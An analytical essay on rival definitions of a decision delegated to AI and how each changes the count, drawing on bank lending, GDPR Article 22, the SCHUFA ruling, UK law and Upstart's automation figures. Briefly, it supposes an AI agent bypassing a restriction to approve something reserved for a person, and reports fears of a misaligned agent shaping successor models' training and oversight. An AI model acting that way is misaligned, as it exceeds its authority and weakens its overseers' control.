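# What counts as a decision delegated to an AI system: rival definitions and what each does to the count

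## What it means to delegate a decision, and why a count needs a definition

Businesses and public bodies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for choices that people used to make alone, such as whom to lend to, which customers to contact and which experiment to run next. Surveys, forecasts and company reports estimate what share of decisions AI now makes. Any such estimate depends on how one defines a decision made by AI, and there are several conflicting definitions.

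A woman asks a bank for a car loan. A statistical model calculates a score from her income, debts and payment history. A rule that the bank's credit committee wrote last year compares the score with a cut-off and sends her file to the "approve" queue. A clerk opens the file, looks at a summary screen and clicks a button, and the money goes out that afternoon.

The decision to lend could be attributed to the clerk, the committee or the model. Formally, the clerk decided, since the loan required the click. But if the clerk approves every file in that queue, the score and the cut-off had already determined the outcome before the file reached the desk. The committee chose the cut-off, but its members knew nothing about this applicant. The model's score was the only step that depended on her circumstances, but the model had no authority to lend.

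### Decision, delegation, authority and autonomy

For the purpose of counting, a decision is a choice between options. A delegated decision is one that an AI system settles under authority that people gave it. Most of the disagreement is about the word "settles", but the authority condition also excludes some decisions. If an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions over many steps) bypasses a restriction and approves something its owner had reserved for a person, it has made a decision that nobody delegated.

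Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task means not only dividing up work but also assigning authority and responsibility for it, which involves accountability for the outcome. They also normally presume that the task is harder than one a simple subroutine would handle. By that usage, the bank's routing rule, which compares two numbers, hardly counts as a delegate, though the scoring model might.

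*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds the stricter condition that delegation lasts only while someone retains authority over how the agent pursues its goals, such as the authority to revoke or override those goals. Once nobody does, the agent is "autonomous", even if someone can still switch it off. By this standard, almost everything that banks and software companies call autonomous is delegated, because the owner can still withdraw the mandate.

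Most writers use "autonomy" more loosely, to describe something that varies by degree. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, defines it as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. According to the framework, the software around a model may include approval checkpoints, which govern how much autonomy the agent has. This looser sense is the one that matters for counting. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from authority. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, while autonomy reflects how independently the agent makes them in practice.

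A system can have broad authority and low autonomy, or the reverse. Suppose a bank lets one system decide loan applications of any size, but the system consults an underwriter at three points in every file. Another system may decide only whether to ask an applicant for a missing payslip, and no employee ever reviews what it does. A survey that measures only autonomy will rank the payslip system above the lending system, which is probably the reverse of the ranking that most people who commission such surveys want.

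*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ties autonomy to how far an agent's makers designed it to run without its user's involvement. Trumpler and colleagues look at what happens once the agent runs. An auditor could establish autonomy by design from the specification but would need logs to establish autonomy in practice, and the two could differ widely if users have learned to click through every checkpoint.

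### The steps of a decision

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, treats a decision as a process rather than a single event, and divides it into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the outcome. An older division, from Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), is more useful for counting because it isolates the moment of choice. The two economists wanted to explain why large corporations, mutual funds and charities survive even though the people who run them bear little of the financial result, and they split the decision process into four steps.

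| Step | Fama and Jensen's meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | The model scores the file and the rule puts it forward |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals to carry out | The clerk clicks "approve" |
| Implementation | Carrying out the ratified choice | Payment software sends the money |
| Monitoring | Measuring how well the decision-makers perform, and rewarding them accordingly | The risk department reviews defaults |

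Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations protect the people who bear the risk by separating management from control, so that no one person has exclusive rights to both over the same decision.

The bank's arrangement fits this pattern, with software managing and people controlling. If a junior loan officer had drawn up the proposal instead of the model, few would say that the officer alone had made the decision. This supports crediting the clerk, but only if the control is effective, and a list of who performs each step cannot establish that. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the distinction between formal and real authority to argue that a system that draws up the menu of options can acquire real authority while managers keep formal authority.

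AI can handle any of the four steps without handling the rest. MIT CISR describes a telecommunications company, One New Zealand, that uses several arrangements at once. Fifteen agents analyse its network data and a supervising agent recommends how to manage power use, but people make the decision, so AI handles only initiation. In marketing, an agent builds lists of customers to target, and staff review the lists before a campaign starts. In customer service, agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in the company's app, within guardrails that managers set. AI seems to have taken over ratification as well in this case, while a named business owner stays accountable for monitoring.

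Other schemes divide the process differently. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) starts one step earlier, with the trigger that makes a decision necessary, and allows for a control after the decision and another after its execution. It then sorts whole processes into system agency, mixed agency and user agency. The car loan would fall under mixed agency, a category that a yes-or-no count lacks.

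Mixed cases may well become the usual ones if people get what they ask for. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine scenarios from a pool of 45, ranging from travel booking to emotional support. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting AI do much of a task while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. The car loan case has the same arrangement, in which AI does the work and a person ratifies it.

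AI companies show most clearly how much the choice of step matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, tracks the delegation of AI research to AI agents. It separates executing work, reviewing that work and making decisions, and it divides decision-making into setting research directions and authorising major steps. These categories roughly match Fama and Jensen's. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged as of November 2026. People there read about 50 records of agent activity a week, which the report estimates is no more than roughly one in a million. Yet humans still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Anthropic could therefore be said to have delegated nearly all of its execution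 and review but none of the decisions with the largest consequences.

Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Pistillo and colleagues take the rise as a sign that high-level decisions are passing to AI agents. But "leads" is one level on a scale of automation, and at that level people still supervise, correct course and approve the outputs. The 26% is a share of work, and how much of it is also a share of decisions depends on how much people decide when they approve those outputs.

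### The share as a fraction

The AI share is the number of delegated decisions divided by the number of all decisions in a stated domain and period. In a slightly more general form:

AI share = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here i runs over every decision in the domain and period, dᵢ is 1 if decision i passes the test for being delegated and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is the weight decision i carries. Anyone using the formula has to choose which decisions to include, what test to apply and how to weight each decision.

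The car loan is hard to count under the test, d, because it adds one or zero to the numerator depending on who is treated as having made the decision.

The unit of count, i, is what the analyst treats as one decision. The loan could count as one decision or as four (scoring, routing, approval and payment). If the analyst instead treats setting the cut-off as the decision, then the committee made one decision last year, and the thousands of loans since then only applied it.

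The weight, w, matters whenever decisions differ in size. Suppose an AI system grants a £500 overdraft without asking anyone, and on the same day a banker grants a £500,000 mortgage after reviewing the file for an hour. The AI share is 50% by number of decisions and about 0.1% by money lent.

British financial regulators' figures show how easy it is to overlook the unit being counted. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of AI use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The next survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), also produced a figure of 2%. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of responding institutions had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The matching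 figures don't show that nothing changed in two years, because the first is a share of use cases and the second is a share of institutions, about 100 of which completed the questionnaire and described themselves. Neither is a share of decisions, and one use case might produce a decision a month while another produces a million a day.

Forecasts have the same gap. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted that AI agents would augment or automate half of business decisions by 2027. Eight days later, it predicted that agentic AI would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028. Neither announcement defined "decision".

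Most of the dispute concerns the test, on which there are four main positions:

- An AI system has decided only when no person signed off, that is, when nobody recorded an approval of that particular decision before it took effect.
- An AI system has also decided when a person signed off without any independent judgement that could have changed the result.
- When a system acts inside limits that people set in advance, such as a spending cap, the decision belongs to the people who set the limits.
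- Delegation comes in degrees, so each decision should get a place on a scale instead of a yes or a no.

The car loan is the clerk's decision if only unsigned decisions count as delegated, so the count is zero. If empty approvals count too, we can't classify the loan until we know whether the clerk ever turns down a file from the "approve" queue, and why. Under both definitions, the loan would become the AI's decision if the bank removed the clerk and let the rule release the money. It would still be the committee's decision under a definition based on who sets the limits. On a scale of delegation, removing the clerk would move the loan up by about one step.

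### Who wants the number

None of these positions is simply a mistake, partly because the people who ask for the number want it for different things.

Financial regulators worry about what many systems do at once. If trading programs at several firms respond to similar signals, they may buy or sell together and amplify a swing in the market. 凤凰网 also cites a Wharton School simulation in which programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by reacting to one another. Having a person approve each trade would give limited protection if every trader were approving much the same recommendation in the same minute. To measure this risk, it makes sense to weight decisions by the money involved and to include recommendations that people almost always follow.

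Companies mostly want to know what they can safely automate and who answers for the result. MIT CISR's researchers, who interviewed 27 executives at nine companies, advise sorting decisions by how ambiguous they are and how much harm an error would do. The company One New Zealand deploys no agent without a named owner accountable for its outcomes. A manager at such a company has good reason to think of the agent's actions as the owner's decisions and to count each case separately, since the number of cases determines the staff time saved.

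Researchers who study loss of human control are concerned with a rarer kind of delegation. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will unknowingly hand its research to an AI agent whose goals differ from the company's, and that this agent will then influence how the company trains and tests the next generation of models. Decisions to approve a large training run, deploy a model or weaken the oversight of other agents matter far more here than the rest. An average over all decisions could stay low even if AI led every task in one line of research, so they ask for figures by type of task and a list of the decisions each company reserves for people. Companies now disclose such information voluntarily and "each according to its own metrics". Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a common standard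 for reporting it.

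## Counting only decisions that no human signs off

Under the narrowest definition, a decision is delegated only if no human signs off on it, so the clerk's click makes the car loan a human decision even if the clerk never read the file.

The main advantage of this test is that nobody has to guess what the clerk was thinking. Loan software records who approved each file and when, so an auditor can pull 200 files, check each for a name and a time earlier than the payment, and reach the same total as any other auditor. To find out whether the clerk exercised judgement, the auditor would have to interview the clerk, measure how long each file stayed open or plant wrong files in the queue, and two auditors could easily disagree about the results.

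Stored approvals also allow comparisons over time. If the bank logged them the same way in 2022 and 2026, an analyst can calculate the share of decisions that no human signed off in each year, even if nobody measured it in 2022. The analyst can probably never find out how carefully the clerks read their files in 2022. Analysts can also compare firms that keep similar records. EU law already requires online platforms to state, for each post they remove, whether they used automated means.

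A sign-off also identifies someone who had the formal authority to refuse. If the loan turns out to be unlawful, a court can ask that person why they approved it. Without a sign-off, the court has to turn to whoever chose the system or set the cut-off. The narrow definition depends only on the step Fama and Jensen call ratification. One reason to single out that step is that it is the last point at which a person could have stopped the loan.

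### The "solely" test in Article 22

The best-known legal version of this definition is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

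AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with listed exceptions. A firm may decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Breaches can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

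Suppose the bank in the car loan example is in the EU. On a literal reading, the clerk's click keeps the loan outside Article 22, so the bank needs no exception. If the bank removes the clerk but keeps the same score and cut-off, it has to show that one of the exceptions applies and probably has to offer applicants a way to reach a person. Courts and legislators have since asked for more than a click, in the EU's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores and in the UK's test of "meaningful human involvement". Both bring the law closer to a definition based on how the decision is made rather than on whether a person signs it off.

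Even on the literal reading, a count of Article 22 decisions would not give the share of decisions delegated to AI. The article covers only decisions about individuals, so it leaves out an agent that manages the power use of a phone network. But "automated processing" includes very simple software, so a rule that rejects everyone who earns less than £15,000 would count, even though it involves no AI.

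In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Much of the change concerns the exception for contracts. At present a critic can argue that an automated decision is never "necessary" for a loan contract if a clerk could have made it. The Commission's text would allow firms to use the exception even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

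The proposal changes when a firm may decide by software alone but not the meaning of "solely", so an analyst would classify any given loan the same way before and after. The share of decisions made solely by software could still rise, because some banks that now keep a clerk involved to avoid Article 22 might stop doing so. That rise would reflect a real change in practice, which the narrow definition would capture.

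The change is far from certain to become law. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed on their formal position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). If that position also drops the changes, the Commission's version would need the European Parliament's support to come back. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that, as of 25 October, Parliament still had no position of its own. The existing article applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

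### A lender that publishes its share

The American company Upstart runs a lending marketplace where its AI models assess borrowers for banks, credit unions and investors. Every quarter it publishes a "Percentage of Loans Fully Automated". The figure was 91% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier, according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a report to the US securities regulator.

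Upstart divides the number of loans "originated end-to-end with no human involvement required by the Company" by the number of loans originated in the same period. It presents the resulting percentage as a driver of its profit margin and operating efficiency, so it reports the figure mainly to inform investors about costs.

Upstart's measure of full automation is stricter in one respect than asking whether anyone signed off. If an employee has to check a borrower's payslip, the loan does not count as fully automated, even if the model set the interest rate and nobody reviewed the decision to lend. Some of the 9% of loans that are not fully automated may therefore still count as delegated to the AI under the narrow definition.

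The larger problem is that the percentage covers only loans that Upstart's marketplace made. Upstart also reports a conversion rate, which is the number of loans divided by the number of genuine requests for a rate. In the second quarter it was 19.7%. So out of every 1,000 requests, about 197 led to a loan, and about 179 of those loans were fully automated. The 91% excludes the other 803 requests, which include people the models turned down and, presumably, people who declined an offer.

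The share of requests with no human involvement would be about 98% if software alone handled all 803, and about 18% if an employee had to step in on every one. The true share is probably near the top of that range, since a company that automates most of its loans has little reason to use staff time on requests that don't become loans. But the 91% figure isn't enough to confirm this, and it leaves out refusals, which are the decisions the GDPR's preamble uses as its example. Upstart plans to stop reporting the conversion rate from the first quarter of 2027, after which outsiders won't be able to make this calculation.

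The percentage also depends on the words "by the Company", which in the filing mean Upstart and its subsidiaries. *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) explains that the lenders of record are partner banks. An officer at one of those banks could therefore look at a loan file without affecting the percentage. Upstart now wants its own national bank to become the main originator. If it gets one, the bank's staff would work for "the Company", and a loan would drop out of the count if one of them looked at its file.

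"End-to-end" has two meanings, depending on the product. For personal loans, it covers everything from the first request to the payment of the money. For car loans and home equity lines of credit (loans secured on the value of a home), it stops at approval, because local rules and outside parties require a person to act before the money goes out. Stopping there is sensible if the decision to lend is what matters, but it means a home equity line can count as fully automated even though a person had to act before the borrower received anything. Upstart leaves its revolving credit product, Cash Line, out of the percentage, reasoning that drawing again on an approved line involves no further automation.

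An average over all products can also hide large changes in one of them. Automatic approvals of home loans rose from under 1% in June 2025 to 20% in October, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Upstart said in its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that more than a quarter of home loans were fully automated by the first quarter of 2026. The overall figure was 91% in both the third quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2026, presumably because home loans are too few to move it.

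The 91% is the share of completed loans that needed no work from Upstart's own staff. Upstart defines its terms, which Gartner did not do in its forecasts, and investors can follow the number from quarter to quarter. The figure isn't wrong, but quoting it as the share of lending decisions made by AI changes both the numerator and the denominator.

### What a single click does to the count

If the bank in the car loan example removes its clerk, the rule releases the money for all 10,000 car loans it makes each year, and the narrow AI share is 100%. If a new manager then asks for a three-second confirmation click on every file, the share falls to zero, even though the same people get the same loans at the same rates. The clicks take a little over eight hours a year in total, or about one working day.

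Some firms add nominal reviewers to escape a law, but the share of decisions without human sign-off can change just as much by accident, for instance when a software update adds or removes a confirmation screen. This weakens the argument about comparisons over time, because sign-off counts are comparable only while the approval procedure stays the same. Companies tend to redesign their procedures when they bring in AI.

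Bulk approvals are also hard to classify. Suppose the clerk selects 500 files and presses "approve all". The narrow definition requires an approval of the particular decision, and it is doubtful that the clerk gave 500 of those, yet the software may write the clerk's name and the time into all 500 records. The auditor could refuse to count approvals with identical times, but 500 separate clicks in four minutes would raise the same doubt. If the auditor also rejects approvals for being too quick, the test is no longer just whether a sign-off exists, and it loses some of the objectivity that made it attractive.

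### Hidden human labour

When a person clicks to approve a choice that software has in effect already made, the decision looks human. In other cases, people do work that customers believe software is doing. *Robot Rights?* (2020) argued that seemingly autonomous systems are always human-machine systems and depend on badly paid "microwork" that users rarely see.

When counting decisions, it matters when people do the work behind an AI system. Much of it is labelling the images and other data that developers use to train a model. Someone who labelled pictures of payslips two years ago contributed to the model, but didn't decide whether today's applicant gets a loan. If that work made a decision human, the share of decisions made by AI would be zero by definition.

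A count that treats every unsigned decision as the AI's can include live cases that people decided. Suppose a lender advertises instant decisions by AI but sends difficult applications to a contractor, whose workers choose "approve" or "refuse" on a screen that returns their answer as the model's output. The lender's records contain no sign-off, because nobody approved a proposal, so the count would attribute these decisions to the AI. The analyst needs evidence beyond the missing sign-off to establish that software made the choice. Upstart's definition leaves a small gap here, because the company mentions outsourcing relationships elsewhere in its filing but doesn't specify whether a contractor's work would count as human involvement "by the Company".

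Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a number that would expose such arrangements:

α = decisions made by AI alone / all decisions

Mairittha and colleagues count a decision in the numerator of their ratio, α, if the firm uses the AI's output without human intervention, or if people check it only afterwards or from time to time. This makes α the AI share under the narrow test. Most people who worry about the AI share worry that it is too high, but Mairittha and colleagues treat a low value as the warning sign. If a firm markets a product as AI and α is below 0.5, they call it "Human-Instead-of-AI". They say a healthy product should score between 0.8 and 1, with people handling only the risky or unfamiliar cases. They don't derive the 0.5 threshold, and they accept that it may not suit medicine or aviation.

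They combine the coefficient with an equation for the total cost of running the system:

C = N[α(τ_A + γτ_R) + (1 − α)(τ_A + τ_H)]

N is the number of tasks. τ_A is the cost of running the AI on one task, τ_H is the cost of having a person decide it, and τ_R is the cost of reviewing an AI decision afterwards. γ is how often these reviews happen. The firm pays τ_A on every task, because the AI runs even when a person then decides.

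Mairittha and colleagues applied this to one unnamed product. They found an α of 0.38, with human time making up more than 90% of the resources used for decisions. Ignoring later reviews, each task uses τ_A + 0.62τ_H in total, of which 0.62τ_H is human, so the two figures are compatible if a human decision uses more than about 15 times the resources of an AI one.

The cost equation may be more useful than the coefficient, because an auditor might use it to catch a firm whose records are misleading. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions and reports an α of 0.9. If a human decision costs £5, the lender should be spending about £5,000 on human decisions. If it actually pays a contractor £40,000 to make them, people are probably making about 8,000 of the decisions, and α is nearer 0.2. The auditor would need to know what the contractor's staff do and how long they take, and Mairittha and colleagues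 admit that such data may be hard to get where firms outsource the work. The coefficient alone doesn't help catch a firm with misleading records, because to calculate it the auditor must already know which decisions the AI made by itself, and a firm that conceals its workers hides that information too.

Their main result also has a problem. They report that the product's successor scored 0.45 at first and reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering, which was enough for release. But the 0.85 is the proportion of trial cases on which the AI agreed with a person who decided the same cases without seeing its answers. At a lender whose staff approve 85% of applicants, a program that approved everybody would score 0.85 without assessing anyone. And a system that agrees with people 85% of the time might still go into service with a clerk approving every output, which would make its α in use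 zero. The 0.38 and the 0.85 measure different things, so the gap between them isn't a rise in the AI share.

### Is a count of procedure enough?

A defender of the narrow definition can accept nearly all of this and still argue that counting unsigned decisions is a useful measure of procedure. The count records how many decisions took effect without going through a person who had the right to stop them. It was never meant to measure how much the AI influenced the others. A count of police searches made without a warrant is useful in the same way, because the law requires warrants as a safeguard and anyone can check whether the police had one. That count doesn't measure how carefully judges read the applications for the other searches, and some judges may well sign whatever arrives.

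The defender can add that even a lazy clerk who has approved every file for a year could refuse one tomorrow, perhaps because a news story has made the bank nervous about a certain kind of borrower. Once the bank removes the clerk, nobody is there to refuse. Removing even an empty sign-off therefore changes the bank's procedure, and a definition that treats an empty sign-off the same as none leaves that change out of the count.

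This reply seems right, but it limits what the number can be used for. Anyone who publishes it should call it the share of decisions without a recorded approval, because "decisions made by AI" is a bigger claim. The number also doesn't help a regulator who fears that many traders are approving the same recommendation at once. The reply is also a rather weak defence of reading Article 22 literally. The article's safeguards let an applicant reach a person and contest the result, which is worth little if that person won't look at the file. An applicant whose refusal was signed by a clerk who never opens files arguably has less protection than one whom the software refused openly, since the second can at least invoke the article.

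The narrow share is still a minimum for anyone who cares about influence, provided that no hidden workers are making the decisions. Counting empty approvals as well can raise it by no more than the share of decisions that people signed. Among the completed loans in Upstart's percentage, that is at most 9 percentage points. The gap is much wider in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, where 53% of AI use cases were automated to some degree but not fully autonomous. Whether those cases count depends on what people were doing when they took part.

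## Counting approvals that are only a formality

Under a broader definition, a decision belongs to whoever actually determines the outcome. Car loans count as delegated if the clerk approves them without a review that could have changed the answer, as do the loans that nobody signed.

Adding or removing an approval click that is only a formality can move the narrow share between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't change this broader share. The reasoning, which technology executive Tony Bader gives in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), is that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it.

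### Aghion and Tirole's model

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. They wanted to explain why, for example, top executives who could refuse their divisions' projects often rubber-stamp them.

In the model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose one project or none. The possible projects all look alike at first. Each would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as a better career, and the two may not favour the same one. Some projects are bad enough that neither would pick blindly. The principal investigates, and with probability E she learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The agent also investigates and succeeds with probability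 e. This gives three cases:

- With probability E, the principal is informed. She picks the project she likes best, whether or not the agent proposed it, so she has real authority.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed. He proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is worth more to her than doing nothing and choosing for herself would risk a worse project. He has real authority, although she keeps the right to refuse.
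- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and they choose no project.

Suppose the clerk is the principal and the scoring model is the agent. The clerk learns enough to form her own view of one file in ten (E = 0.1), and the model gives a usable assessment of nine in ten (e = 0.9). The model has real authority with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Out of 10,000 applications, the clerk settles 1,000, the model settles 8,100, and 900 get no loan because neither can assess them. The AI share is 81%, or 89% if the analyst leaves out those 900, while the narrow share is zero if the clerk signs every file.

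Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the clerk's information is independent of the model's. Many lenders would instead send the clerk the files that the model can't assess. If her 1,000 files were exactly those, the model would settle the other 9,000 and its share would be 90%.

The principal also chooses how hard to investigate. Her expected payoff is

u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

B is the profit from the principal's favourite project, α is the average fraction of B she gets when the agent's favourite goes ahead, and g(E) is the cost of investigating. She raises E, her level of checking, until the cost of slightly more checking equals its benefit, (1 − αe)B. That benefit shrinks as the agent becomes better informed (higher e) or its aims get closer to hers (higher α). Even a conscientious clerk therefore checks a better AI system less.

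For illustration, let g(E) = BE²/2, which makes her best choice E = 1 − αe, and let α be 0.9. If the model can assess half the files, she forms her own view of 55% of them and the model's share is 0.45 × 0.5, or about 23%. If the model can assess 90%, she forms her own view of only 19% and its share is about 73%. Her duties are the same in both cases, and so is the narrow share, which is zero. (In the full version, a human agent also works less hard when he expects his boss to overrule him. Software presumably doesn't, so e is fixed here.)

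Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with many subordinates learns less about what each one proposes, and that a principal with a short deadline is more likely to approve after a cursory look. Companies often buy AI because they have too many cases and too little time, so most AI proposals probably reach a reviewer under these conditions.

An uninformed principal can still have some control. In the basic model, she would rather approve any serious proposal than none. But if some proposals would lose her money, she can refuse to approve one until the agent proves that it won't. Similarly, a clerk who requires a verified payslip before approving an applicant keeps a little real authority, even if the clerk knows nothing else about the applicant.

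Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a boss knows what she is approving but lets a minor decision stand so that her staff keep showing initiative. An approval log would look the same in both cases.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under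 Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. The evidence that it affected OQ significantly was the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

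The CJEU was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The judges treated the score, rather than the bank's later refusal, as the decision. They never asked whether anyone at the bank had thought about the application, although the ruling is often read as a ban on rubber-stamping. Suppose an underwriter studies each file for an hour and still refuses nearly everyone with a low score. Aghion and Tirole would say that she is informed and has real authority. Under the ruling, the score could still be an automated decision, because the bank draws strongly on it.

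The evidence for "draws strongly" was a finding about how often banks follow low scores. An analyst can measure that rate without interviewing anyone, but the CJEU set no threshold for it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal scholarship, points out that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. That description covers refusals after low scores, so it doesn't establish that a high score settles an approval.

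It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a bank that scores its own applicants, like the one in the car loan example. The gap in protection arose because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. A bank that does both can explain how it calculated the score.

### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK wrote the broader definition into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The test has applied since 5 February 2026. If a significant decision based on personal data is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and offer much the same safeguards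 as the EU's Article 22.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A decision would apparently avoid the label even if nobody used that opportunity.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the general test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment. A person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate does not meet the test.

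The ICO saw evidence that many hiring decisions at the employers it spoke to were solely automated. Most of these employers believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. In the regulator's case study, software rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager reads the green applications and perhaps some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks on each one.

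One hiring process can therefore contain both kinds of decision. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the software rates 100 of them green, 200 amber and 700 red. If the manager properly reviews all the green applications and half the amber ones, she decides 200 cases and the software decides 800, so the AI share is 80%. An employer that classified the process as a whole would report either 0% or 100%. An employer that examined only the people it hired would probably find careful human review in every case.

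The ICO also doesn't count designing and configuring a scoring model as meaningful involvement, because people do that work long before anyone applies and can't alter a particular result. On that view, the bank's credit committee isn't meaningfully involved in the car loan decision.

The UK test might count fewer decisions than the SCHUFA ruling. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that the Act's safeguards don't cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Decisions by the underwriter who spends an hour on each file and nearly always follows the score would probably fall outside the UK rules. The regulator's guidance isn't settled. The ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026 (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026), and in November it still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions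 as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026).

### What a real review requires

Official bodies largely agree on what a reviewer needs. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector innovation office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, says a review should be timely, meaningful and competent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws on academic work to say that reviewers need a means of intervening, relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that organisations must give them enough time.

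An auditor can observe some of these more easily than others:

| Criterion | What an auditor can observe | What is hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training, experience, results on practice cases | Skill on an unusual case |
| Time | How long each file stayed open, files per reviewer per day | Whether the reviewer was reading |
| Information | What the screen showed, which documents the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer understood them |
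| Power to overturn | Whether the software and the written rules allow an override | Informal pressure not to use it |
| Intentions | Targets, bonuses, instructions from managers | Motives |

An auditor who inspects only the software and the national rules can miss limits on people's power to overturn an algorithm's decisions. In Poland between 2014 and 2019, according to the EDPS, employment advisers had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited them from doing so.

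Targets can be good evidence of intentions, which otherwise seem very hard to measure. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because managers had set targets for the number of notices.

Review time is the simplest measure to log, but a fixed minimum would misclassify many decisions. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Three seconds might be enough for the first task but far too short for the second.

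The criteria are more reliable for identifying formalities than for confirming real reviews. If a clerk had three seconds for a 20-page file, or couldn't reject it, her approval was a formality whatever she says about it. But a clerk who had an hour, full information and the power to refuse may still have approved the file without reading it. An auditor who counts only the approvals that clearly fail a criterion will therefore get a minimum for the number that were formalities.

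Under the EDPS definition, oversight is meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. That condition makes sense for a safeguard but doesn't suit a count of delegated decisions, because a clerk who reads every file and overturns sound proposals out of prejudice is still the one deciding.

### Judging what the reviewer was thinking

The main objection to this definition is that, unlike the narrow test, it requires judging a person's state of mind. The people who know best how carefully someone read a file have reasons not to be candid. The clerk doesn't want to admit that she never reads the files, and her employer may have to offer extra safeguards if she doesn't read them.

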